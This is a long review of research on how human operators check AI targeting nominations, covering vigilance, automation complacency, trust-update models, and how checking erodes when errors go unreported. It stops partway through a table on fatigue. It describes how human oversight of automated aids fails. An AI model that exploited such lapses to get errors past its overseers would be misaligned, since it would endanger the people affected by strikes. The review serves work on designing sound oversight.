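The soldiers' key presses had no effect on the map. Two earlier drone simulations offer evidence on whether that matters. Gunn and colleagues (2005) asked people to watch for threat warnings during a 32-minute simulated mission, and detection fell as the mission went on. In a follow-up, *Detection-Action Linkage in Vigilance* (Parsons, Warm and colleagues, 2007), some observers could destroy the threats they detected. They detected more threats and felt less stress than observers who could only report them. According to Wohleber and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the follow-up, their detection also did not decline over time.

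In a targeting cell, an operator who approves a nomination sets an attack in motion, but one who catches an error sees nothing happen. If the chance to act keeps people alert for the things they can act on, it should help operators spot real targets more than it helps them spot the software's mistakes.

The tank experiment is another reason for caution, because its participants' accuracy fell even though they authorized or refused a strike on every photograph. With the 60 percent aid, accuracy began to fall only after 45 minutes, when a mission as short as Gunn and colleagues' would already have ended.

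### A drift towards "no signal"

Carson, Menke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Mechanisms Underlying Time-on-Task Effects in Decision-Making Tasks*, reanalysed data from 68 people who worked on three consecutive days. They did a target verification task and an image recognition task, with a complex decision task in between. In both verification and recognition, hit rates fell, as expected with fatigue, but participants also became faster and correctly answered "no signal" more often. Carson and colleagues explain both changes by a growing tendency to answer "no signal", which they attribute to a mixture of fatigue, learned strategy, fading memory and interference between memories.

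The result's meaning for a confirming operator depends on what counts as the signal, which the study's abstract does not define. If hits fall from 80 to 70 percent while correct "no signal" answers rise from 80 to 88 percent, then under the standard signal detection model sensitivity stays at about 1.7 and only the criterion changes. The table shows what this shift would mean for confirmation decisions under each definition of the signal.

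| What "signal" means | Catch rate | Correct nominations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine target | 80% → 88% | 20% → 30% |
| An error in the nomination | 80% → 70% | 20% → 12% |

If the signal is a genuine target, a "no signal" response means rejecting the nomination, and wrong approvals fall from 20 to 12 per 100 wrong nominations. If the signal is an error, the same response means approving the nomination, and wrong approvals rise from 20 to 30 per 100. The name "target verification" is some evidence that the signal is a genuine target, but not enough to settle the question.

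A similar drift appears in visual search, where its meaning is clear. In *Time on task effects during interactive visual search* (2024), which concerns the kind of search that airport screeners do, participants became faster and more likely to answer "absent" (no target found) as the experiments went on. If operators carry the same habit into confirmation, they will increasingly reject marked objects as non-targets.

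People may instead drift towards whichever answer has usually been right, as participants did in the timing experiment by Skinner and colleagues. With accurate targeting software, that answer is "approve", so this habit would produce *more* wrong approvals. Experiments on searching for rare targets can't be used to distinguish the two habits, because both lead to the same answers there, but in confirmation they lead to opposite answers. The falling dependence in the tank experiment is evidence against a drift towards approval, but only for software that is often wrong.

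### Recent tests with military personnel

A US Navy experiment comes closer to the real job. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor searched sonar images in which software had circled possible targets. They accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its exact error rates are secret, but the researchers set them to match those of systems in service.

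Participants went without sleep through four sessions of up to three hours each, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. again. They worked without the software in one of the first two sessions. When they used it, their detection accuracy held steady across the sessions, but their trust in it fell and their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat.

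Smith and colleagues had predicted that the software would protect accuracy against fatigue. Their study cannot confirm this, because nobody worked without the software at night and accuracy might have held without it. Fatigue and experience also rose together. By the last session, participants were most tired and had seen the most false alarms, so either could have lowered their trust. The accuracy measure covers more than the catch rate, because it includes targets that participants found or missed themselves. The study compares whole sessions, so its main results concern time awake, not time on task.

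Other recent tests are much shorter. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew a virtual-reality mission while judging target propositions attributed to AI drones. Each proposition described where a target lay in relation to a landmark, and the aircrew had ten seconds to mark it correct or incorrect. A 15-minute flight included only ten propositions, half of them wrong, so the test could not show a slow decline in checking or the effect of a mostly correct aid.

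On the first flight, the aircrew made errors about half the time, no better than chance. One group then spent 45 minutes on 160 practice judgments with feedback, and its error rate fell from 48 to 25 percent the next day. The other group's rate fell from 51 to 43 percent, which was not statistically significant. In a longer test, gains as large as the trained group's could hide a decline from fatigue if participants are still learning the task.

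## What a run of correct recommendations does to checking

In the drone simulations, participants followed the software less as they saw more of its mistakes. More accurate software would show them fewer mistakes, and the usual worry is that it leads to complacency, or too little checking. According to *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, NASA was already using the word "complacency" to classify aircraft incidents in 1976, but nobody had yet shown in an experiment that complacency makes people miss things. The report describes one of the first attempts to do so.

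### Gauges that a computer was also watching

The best-known version of the experiment appeared a year later in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put 40 people through a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The Navy report describes the same set-up in more detail, with 24 participants. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks level, while a computer monitored four engine gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from its normal position. The computer usually caught the fault, turned on a red light and fixed it within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

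For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5 percent) or 9 of 16 (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose computer had a constant reliability were catching far fewer of the faults it missed than the others were.

The Navy report fits poorly with the claim, for which this result is often cited, that people relax when a machine is reliable. People caught about as few of the missed faults with the 56 percent computer as with the 87.5 percent one, which Parasuraman and colleagues called somewhat surprising. The 56 percent computer missed seven faults every ten minutes, so it did not produce a long run of successes. Before the experimenters turned the computer off for the last 20 minutes, it had left 70 faults for each person in the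 constant 56 percent group to find and 45 for each person in the alternating group. The constant group did worse even though it had more practice at finding faults.

The Navy report's explanation is that people form a fixed view of a machine early on and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way. The procedure may have helped keep that view in place, because a fault that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds. A participant who was looking elsewhere may never have known that the computer had missed it.

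In the Navy report, the gap grew mainly because the alternating group improved, passing 80 percent detection after the fourth block, while the constant group stayed low. Both groups had detected most faults when they watched the gauges without the computer. Detection therefore seems to have dropped soon after the computer took over, and only the alternating group, whose computer kept changing, recovered. When the computer stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

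The effect also depended on participants having other tasks. When the gauges were the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. In the three-task version, the experimenters had partly asked participants to look away from the gauges, by telling them to concentrate on the other two tasks while the computer watched the gauges, and to step in if it failed.

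The computer's errors in this experiment were faults it failed to flag, which the catch rate does not include. For operators who confirm targets, a wrong nomination appears on the screen and requires an answer, so they cannot miss it simply by looking at another window. But an operator who also has to answer messages and follow a second video feed has the same reason to spend less time on the nomination.

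### A single failure

A computer that fails every few minutes does not represent very reliable software well. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made the computer fail only once in a 30-minute session, either in the first ten minutes or in the last ten. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only watched the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

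When people did all three flight tasks, more of them caught an early failure than a late one. The same happened in the simple vigilance task, but people who only watched the gauges did equally well at both times. The three-task group was also worse at catching the computer's failure than people without a computer's help were at spotting engine faults.

Because performance also fell in the simple task, the late misses in the flight simulation could come from the ordinary vigilance decrement, from growing confidence in the computer, or from both. The comparison with unaided monitoring is better evidence that the computer made people less watchful.

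*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) followed people for longer. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and the researchers tested whether they would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. At levels of reliability that Bailey and Scerbo considered realistic, participants monitored the system very poorly. Their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays took more thought to read. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the paper, found that monitoring of the highly reliable systems kept declining as experience grew.

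This is the most direct laboratory evidence that experience with reliable automation weakens monitoring. People also trusted the system more when it was more reliable, and those who trusted it more monitored it less well. That correlation does not show that trust caused the poor monitoring, because a person who seldom looks at the displays sees fewer failures and so has less reason to distrust the system.

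The aid's first failure can surprise a person only once, so an experiment with one failure gets a single result from each person, either caught or missed. Measuring how often people catch the failure after one, two and three hours requires a separate group for each duration. Each group also has to be large, because if the true catch rate were 70 percent, a group of 20 would often show a rate anywhere from 50 to 90 percent.

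### The first wrong diagnosis

Two German experiments come closer to target confirmation, because participants had to accept or reject a specific recommendation and could inspect the evidence first. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 2012) trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, an alarm came on. The student had to find the cause and order the right repair, while also recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicking on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

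Of the 56 students in the first experiment, 14 worked without an aid and 42 had one that diagnosed the fault. For 14 of those 42, the aid did nothing else. For another 14 it also listed what to do, and for the last 14 it carried out the whole repair once the student approved its diagnosis. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the experimenters could record what each student looked at. They had worked out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could tell whether a check was complete.

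The students used the aid for three 40-minute blocks. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed the last one. The experimenters had warned everyone that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis. The acceptance rate was 43 percent with the diagnosis alone, 50 percent with the list of actions and 36 percent with the automatic repair, but these differences were not statistically significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not unusually hard to diagnose.

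The version that carried out the repair most resembles a system that starts an attack once the operator approves. Students using it accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others, but they found faults fastest. For the most complex faults, a full check meant changing a setting and watching the result, and these students were more likely to skip that step. They still opened the readings they needed, which took one click each, but were less willing to do the checks that took more work.

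Other studies suggest that the form of the advice matters more than this experiment indicates. Manzey and colleagues describe experiments on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft and on people making simulated command-and-control decisions. In both, the aid's errors did more harm when it recommended a particular action than when it only supplied information.

### Looking but not seeing

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. A failure to check explains the mistake for only the other 7.

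Over the three blocks with the aid, the students opened about 93 percent of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall significantly. But they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient, since the students were learning which readings mattered.

Students who caught the error spent much longer on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis than they had on earlier readings, while those who missed it spent their usual amount of time. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had kept up the routine of checking but stopped thinking about what they saw. They called this "looking but not seeing" and compared it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

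The timing is limited evidence. Students who noticed a contradiction would naturally stop to study it, so the extra time may have been a result of catching the error rather than the reason they caught it. The second experiment therefore tested what people had taken in. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported its results, from 88 engineering students who all used the version that carried out the repair. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's last diagnosis, which was wrong, and the experimenters asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

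Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as they would have expected if the aid had been right, but the display had shown it to be much lower. The fifth student remembered all the contradictory evidence but could not clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis anyway. Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

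These answers support the idea of looking without seeing, but they come from only a handful of people and depend on memory. A student might have noticed the low flow, dismissed it, and then remembered it as normal after approving the diagnosis. This is possible even though the questions came immediately after the decision, which left little time for forgetting.

A record of what an operator opened does not show that the operator examined it. A targeting system could log that an analyst enlarged the image, opened the earlier footage and stayed on the page for 15 seconds before approving. Most of the students in the first experiment who accepted the wrong diagnosis would have had an equally good record. Time on the page would not have identified these students beforehand either, because until the aid made its mistake, they spent as long on each reading as the students who caught the error.

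Timing records could also help show whether analysts notice wrong nominations. If analysts spend no longer on nominations that later prove wrong than on correct ones, they probably are not noticing the difference. This comparison requires knowing which nominations were wrong, and in combat that information may arrive late or never.

### Whether a longer run does more harm

The second experiment also tested whether more successes make people more likely to miss the first failure. Half of the students saw five correct diagnoses over 30 minutes before the final wrong one, and the other half saw 20 over two hours. Within each half, some students had seen the aid fail at the start. Everyone expected to work for five 30-minute blocks, so nobody could tell when the session was about to end. This should have prevented the late burst of effort seen in the drone simulation.

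The table shows how many of the 22 students in each group accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 (27%) | 3 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 (0%) | 2 (9%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students were not significantly more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after a longer run. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after the longer run, but the groups were small. For these students, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the longer run extends from a 37-percentage-point fall in wrong approvals to a 10-point rise. The experiment does not support the idea that checking declines steadily over the first 20 successes, but it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

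One early failure made more difference, cutting wrong approvals from 20.4 to 4.5 percent. Those percentages represent nine people and two people, and the difference only just reaches statistical significance on an exact test. Students who had seen the failure also opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for those who had not, and this difference lasted for the full two hours. A later section covers training that deliberately uses this effect.

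After the early failure, students' trust in the aid dropped sharply, then slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, while their checking stayed nearly complete. Among students who had not seen a failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, and checking again did not change significantly. Growing trust therefore did not lead to less checking within two hours, though it might over a longer period.

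The rate of wrong approval for a first failure was 43 percent in the first experiment and about 20 percent in the second. Earlier studies with similar versions of the simulation found rates from 21 to 75 percent. Students in the second experiment had to pass a practical test before taking part, and they may have been better at reading the system. But with so much variation between similar experiments, none of these figures is a good estimate for a targeting cell.

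Manzey and colleagues point out that the effects of experience usually develop over months and years in real work, but their experiments had to compress them into a few hours. It is hard to say how much this changed the results. A student who has used an aid for two hours still remembers being warned about it that morning, but an analyst in the third month of a deployment may not.

### Fatigue and experience in the same hour

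Most of these experiments, like the drone simulation, cannot separate fatigue from experience with the machine, and a little algebra shows why that matters. Suppose the chance of catching the first failure falls by *a* percentage points for each hour on task and by *b* points for each correct recommendation seen. If recommendations arrive at a steady *k* per hour, then after *t* hours the person has seen about *kt* of them, and the total fall is

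*at* + *bkt* = (*a* + *bk*)*t*

An experiment at a single pace measures only the sum *a* + *bk*. If people see ten correct recommendations an hour and their catch rate falls by 6 points an hour, the results would be the same whether fatigue caused the whole drop (*a* = 6, *b* = 0) or experience did (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.6).

If operators in a targeting cell reviewed 40 correct nominations an hour, they would still lose 6 points an hour if fatigue caused the decline, but 24 if experience with the aid caused it. A night's sleep would reverse only the loss from fatigue. Real declines would not follow straight lines, but the same difficulty would arise.

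If fatigue makes people follow an aid less, as Wohleber and colleagues suspected, and a run of correct recommendations makes them follow it more, the two effects could cancel out in an experiment even if both were strong. This may be one reason the students did no worse after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. The longer run took four times as long, although breaks of about three minutes between blocks may have reduced the fatigue.

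Some comparisons avoid the problem by holding time constant. In the gauge experiments, people whose computer had constant reliability worked for as long as people whose computer's reliability changed, so fatigue alone cannot explain the gap between them. Nor can it explain the gap between students who saw the aid fail at the start and those who did not. These comparisons show that people's experience with a machine affects how well they check it, but not how much each additional success worsens their checking.

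The work by Bailey and Scerbo offers a better clue, because people rest between sessions but keep their experience of the machine. A decline from one session to the next is therefore hard to attribute to time on task. Boredom with the experiment might explain some of the decline, but it cannot explain all of it if monitoring declined only with highly reliable systems, as Bailey's summary suggests.

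*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested 16 volunteers with automation of varying reliability and found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable it was. The researchers had expected more mind wandering with reliable automation, because people would become complacent. The result suggests that some lapses come from having little to do, however reliable the machine is. With only 16 people, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

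The confusion also affects studies of machines that get worse gradually. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* analyses data from people who inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid whose reliability dropped. It estimates how large the drop had to be for half of them to report a failure within a given length of monitoring. This is more informative than recording only when each person first complained. But people who monitor for longer have more evidence of the machine's errors and are also more tired, so if they notice smaller drops, that does not mean their attention has held up.

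A cleaner experiment would vary the pace and the rest breaks separately. Three groups would each see 20 correct recommendations, one in half an hour, one in two hours, and one over several days, and then all would see the same incorrect one. The groups would be equally good at catching the error if only experience mattered, while the two-hour group would do worst if only fatigue mattered. Because a faster pace can itself affect performance, the researchers would also need to have everyone judge the final item at the same speed.

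### People also ignore good aids

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse, in which people rely on a machine too much, as complacent operators do, from disuse, in which they neglect a machine that would help them. Much of the laboratory evidence on diagnostic aids points to disuse.

In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a signal detection task with and without an aid. The researchers varied how reliable the aid was and how hard the task was. People always did worse than they could have by best combining the aid's advice with their own judgment, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their dependence on the aid enough when it was better or when they needed it more, which made them substantially less accurate than they could have been.

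*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, another recent study, found that people sorting shapes were more likely to use an aid when the task was difficult, and that it influenced them more. This is compatible with the previous result, because people can depend on an aid more in hard tasks and still not depend on it enough.

The life-support experiment also shows why following an aid can be sensible. When the aid was right, students using it ordered the correct repair almost every time, while those working alone averaged 91 percent over the same blocks. Counting the final error, which 43 percent of the aided students missed, students with the aid still handled about 98 percent of the 19 faults correctly, compared with about 91 percent for those without it. If every mistake mattered equally, the aid would have been worth having despite the wrong approvals.

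Some mistakes in targeting are worse than others, and this changes what counts as underuse. The table shows the best catch rate under two goals for the operator in the earlier signal detection example, who has a sensitivity of 2. The first goal is to make as few mistakes as possible. The second is the same, except that one wrong approval counts as much as 20 false rejections.

| Share of nominations that are correct | Best catch rate if all mistakes count equally | Best catch rate if a wrong approval counts 20 times as much | Correct nominations rejected in the second case |
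|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46% | 92% | 27% |
| 95% | 32% | 85% | 16% |
| 99% | 10% | 58% | 4% |

As the software improves, the best catch rate falls, whether the goal is total accuracy or also counts wrong approvals as worse than wrong rejections. With fewer wrong nominations to find, a larger share of the operator's suspicions are false alarms, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence before rejecting. A falling catch rate therefore does not prove complacency. But the best rate depends heavily on the goal. If the software is right 95 percent of the time, an operator who catches 60 percent of its errors is rejecting too readily if only total accuracy matters, but approving too readily if wrong approvals are 20 times as bad as wrong rejections.

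Studies that score people on overall accuracy may therefore classify caution as disuse even when a commander would consider it proper. They still show that people do not automatically defer to a reliable aid.

Operators who underuse a reliable aid by overruling it too often can still miss nearly all of its errors. Suppose that software is right 95 percent of the time and an operator rejects 5 percent of its nominations at random. The operator's approval rate matches the software's accuracy, but the operator catches only 5 percent of the errors. Overall accuracy is 90.5 percent, whereas approving everything would have given 95 percent.

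Differences between the tasks may explain why some experiments find complacency and others find disuse. In the gauge and life-support simulations, checking the machine took time away from other work, so people did less of it. In a typical signal detection task, the evidence is already in front of people, who can't help forming their own impression and then give it too much weight. An operator confirming targets could make either mistake. When the image is on the screen and easy to read, the greater risk may be that the operator overrules correct nominations. When checking means searching through old footage while the queue grows, the operator is more likely to approve nominations without checking them properly.

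## How trust is updated when errors are rare and often unseen

Before their life-support experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues set out a common explanation of how experience changes checking, based on two feedback loops. Each correct recommendation raises the operator's trust a little, and a more trusting operator puts less effort into checking. As long as the aid is right, skipping a check does no harm, so the operator skips more of them, which psychologists call learned carelessness. When the operator notices a failure, trust falls and checking increases again, and one failure has a stronger effect than one success.

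In that experiment trust followed this pattern, but checking barely changed. Participants learned the outcome of each decision from a warning light, which turned green after a correct repair and stayed red after a wrong one. But an operator who approves a target may never get such feedback.

### Lee and Moray's models

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an influential study that followed trust from trial to trial. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could control its two pumps and heater by hand or leave them on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40.

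Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients, rounded here:

*T*(*t*) = 0.57 *T*(*t*−1) − 0.74 *F*(*t*) + 0.30 *F*(*t*−1) + 0.062 *P*(*t*) − 0.013 *P*(*t*−1)

*T* is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of its best, and *F* is the size of the fault, from 1 for a 15 percent error to 4 for a 35 percent error. The largest fault immediately lowers trust by about three points, even if the plant's performance doesn't suffer. Trust is only half a point lower on the next trial than it would have been without the fault, and 0.3 points lower on the trial after that. Adding information from two and three trials back did not improve Lee and Moray's fit. An operator who followed this equation would behave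 much the same in the third month as in the first week, because only the last few trials affect trust.

Raeth and Reising adapted the equation to a fighter pilot on a three-hour ground-attack mission, adding a longer memory and a term for danger. After two failures of the pilot's decision aid, simulated trust fell to 42 percent of its maximum for an inexperienced pilot and 45 percent for an experienced one. The difference follows from the model's assumption that inexperienced pilots give recent events more weight.

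In a second model, published in 1994, Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise take over by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis, reported that trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation together accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much participants used the three automatic controllers.

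The model fits well, but it describes the use of automation, not trust or the detection of errors. Models of this type also predict each value partly from the previous one, so some of the fit may come from people leaving the controls as they were. Another experiment in the thesis is more directly relevant to checking, because participants looked more often at automation they distrusted.

### Trust as a running count

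Yang and colleagues measured how much trust changes after a single success or failure. They asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with an aid that suggested one picture from each pair. After answering, participants learned whether they were right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. On average, trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct suggestion and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 after a wrong one. At the midpoints of these ranges, one error cancels out nearly three successes. Trust would therefore hold steady with an aid that was right about 74 percent of the time and rise with a more accurate one.

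Trust fell most when the aid's errors misled people. Among participants whose first answer was right, trust fell by 5.0 points when they switched to the aid's wrong answer and by 3.7 when they kept their own. An operator who confirms the aid's nominations mostly learns about errors by catching them, so the errors that operator experiences are mainly the kind that lower trust less.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, calculate trust from a running count of successes and failures. Trust is α/(α + β), the average of a Beta distribution, and lies between 0 and 1. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed beforehand. Each success then adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Most people in their data gave failures more weight than successes.

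In this illustrative example, α starts at 4 and β at 2. A success adds 1 to α, and a noticed failure adds 5 to β. The last column shows what happens if the operator approves the wrong nomination, never finds out, and counts it as a success.

| | Operator notices the error | Operator never learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| After 20 correct nominations | 24/26 = 0.92 | 24/26 = 0.92 |
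| After one wrong nomination | 24/31 = 0.77 | 25/27 = 0.93 |
| After 20 more correct nominations | 44/51 = 0.86 | 45/47 = 0.96 |

After a noticed failure, it takes 60 correct nominations, not 20, to bring trust back to 0.92. A failure also lowers trust less the later it comes. After 1,000 successes, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.998 to 0.993. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, a fault of a given size always lowers trust by the same amount. The two models therefore give different predictions of how an operator with months of good experience would react to a failure. Lee and Moray's data covered three days, and Guo and Yang's about an hour.

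### How well the models predict trust

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while an automated detector looked for threats. The detector was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. For each person, the model used the first ten trust ratings, every tenth rating after that, and the other participants' data. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for another model, OPTIMo.

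The model was less accurate for some people. Four reported almost no trust throughout, and others' trust rose and fell in ways the model did not predict. When the model was corrected with only every twenty-fifth rating, its average error rose to 0.085. An aid that fails at least one time in ten gives people far more failures to learn from than accurate targeting software would.

A newer model from Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, returns to linear equations but uses different ones for good and bad performance, so that trust can fall faster than it rises. They fitted it to data from 51 people supervising simulated search-and-rescue robots. The model also allows for intermittent contact, because the robots send an update only when their status has changed noticeably. A missing update therefore means that little has changed,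 unlike a lack of reports after a strike, which may mean only that nobody has investigated.

The most recent test casts doubt on the idea that people adjust a little after every event. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people. After each decision, the person learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Two-thirds of the time, the estimate did not change. On average, estimates moved about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires, but those that changed moved about as far as it requires. For about a third of the sequences of ten estimates, the best of 18 models was one in which the person never updated.

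Some of those people may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider. People were more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was more surprising. This suggests that an operator's trust in a very reliable aid might hardly change during a long run of successes, then drop sharply when the operator notices a failure.

### When the operator never learns of the error

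Suppose software marks a civilian truck as a military one and the operator approves the strike. Unless somebody investigates and tells the operator, this approval looks the same as a correct one.

An operator who depends on their own checking learns of a software error only by catching it. With an error rate *e* and a catch rate *C*, this happens on average once every 1/(*eC*) nominations. If 1 percent of nominations are wrong, an operator who catches 80 percent of the errors notices one every 125 nominations on average, and an operator who catches 40 percent notices one every 250. At 40 nominations an hour, those gaps last about three hours and a little over six hours.

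Because errors occur irregularly, some gaps between noticed errors will be much longer than average. Over 250 nominations, the operator who catches 80 percent of errors has a 13 percent chance of noticing none, and the operator who catches 40 percent has a 37 percent chance.

An operator who checks less notices fewer of the errors that would prompt closer checking, so the software seems to have improved. Less checking can also hide a real decline in accuracy. If the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent while the share of errors the operator catches falls from 80 to 40 percent, the operator still catches 8 errors per 1,000 nominations, but wrong approvals rise from 2 to 12.

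### Whether silence counts as success

This argument assumes that people treat an approval with no bad news as a success. The best recent evidence on missing feedback supports part of that assumption. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students answered reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one answer. In the third experiment, the chatbot was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about, so following it was a mistake. Other students saw only a one-line hint, which is closer to a recommendation on a targeting screen.

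The table shows how many accepted the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| | Right on the first four | Wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned to ignore an adviser that had misled them, but the adviser's record made no significant difference to those who received none, even though all four of its earlier answers had been wrong. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong chatbot as mistaken more often than the consistently right one, but they followed both about equally on the last question. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which also gave no explicit feedback on AI recommendations, found no learning across participants as a whole.

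Trust did not grow without feedback either. Students in the earlier experiment who received none followed the chatbot no more on later questions than on earlier ones. In the table, the students most likely to accept the wrong answer were those who had seen the chatbot proved right four times. With roughly 40 to 60 people in each group, the gap between 67 and 38 percent is unlikely to be chance. Unconfirmed approvals may therefore raise trust less than confirmed successes do. If each unconfirmed approval added only 0.2 to α in the worked example, 20 of them would raise trust from 0.67 to 0.80, rather than to 0.92.

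Five questions are too few to show a slow drift in trust, and an adviser that is always wrong is very different from one that errs once in a hundred times. An operator who examines the imagery and agrees with the software also gets some confirmation, even if nobody checks the result on the ground. The experiments are stronger evidence that missing feedback stops people from correcting their trust than that it makes trust rise.

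Many studies of trust don't test how people update their trust when errors go unseen, because participants are always told whether the aid was right. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, participants learn after every decision whether the AI was right, and then rate their trust. Guo and Yang's model also assumes this feedback, which they list as one of its limitations.

### How far the loop could run

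Less checking leads to fewer noticed failures, but checking need not fall to nothing. It depends on how strongly operators respond to the failures they still notice. Take two invented operators who each review 1,000 nominations a week, ten of them wrong:

- **Operator A** catches 30 percent of errors when no failures have come to light, plus 5 percentage points for each failure noticed the week before.
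- **Operator B** catches nothing without recent failures, but gains 8 points for each one.

Two hypothetical operators, A and B, each catch 80 percent of the ten errors they face every week, as long as somebody reports all ten to them. If the reports stop, each knows only about the eight errors they caught. Operator A's catch rate falls to 70 percent the following week, then to 65, and settles at 60. Operator B's falls to 64 percent, then to 51, and keeps falling towards zero. Nobody has measured which pattern is closer to real operators. No published study of people who confirm targets has measured the full loop, in which trust affects how they check, checking affects which failures they notice, and the failures they notice affect their trust.

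False rejections could lead operators to trust the software too little. An operator who wrongly rejects a correct nomination believes the software has failed, and without feedback nothing corrects that belief. Suppose 1 percent of nominations are wrong, and an operator catches 80 percent of them but also rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. That operator would count about 58 failures per 1,000 nominations, only 8 of them real. But an operator who begins approving nominations without studying them will make fewer false rejections and also catch fewer real errors.

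### What would break it

To break the loop, the operator has to learn about errors that they didn't catch themselves. A second analyst could recheck a random sample of approvals and report any mistakes to the operator who made them. Investigations after strikes could also help if their findings reached that operator. Supervisors could also plant nominations that they know to be wrong and reveal them afterwards. Operators may catch some obvious errors at a glance, which would keep them slightly distrustful of the aid but wouldn't reveal the subtle errors.

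Feedback on every result might not help. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, 99 of every 100 results would confirm the operator's trust, and in the chatbot experiment a confirmed record of right answers made people more likely to accept the first wrong one. The operator needs to hear about the errors in particular, and probably soon. A report three weeks later, about a nomination the operator no longer remembers, may do little to restore checking.

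## Night work, sleep loss and boredom

Like trust, sleep loss, long hours on shift and boredom can change how closely operators check nominations. An operator working at five in the morning may be affected by all three. People call all three fatigue, but they have different causes and may affect checking in different ways.

| State | Cause | What ends it | Expected effect on verification |
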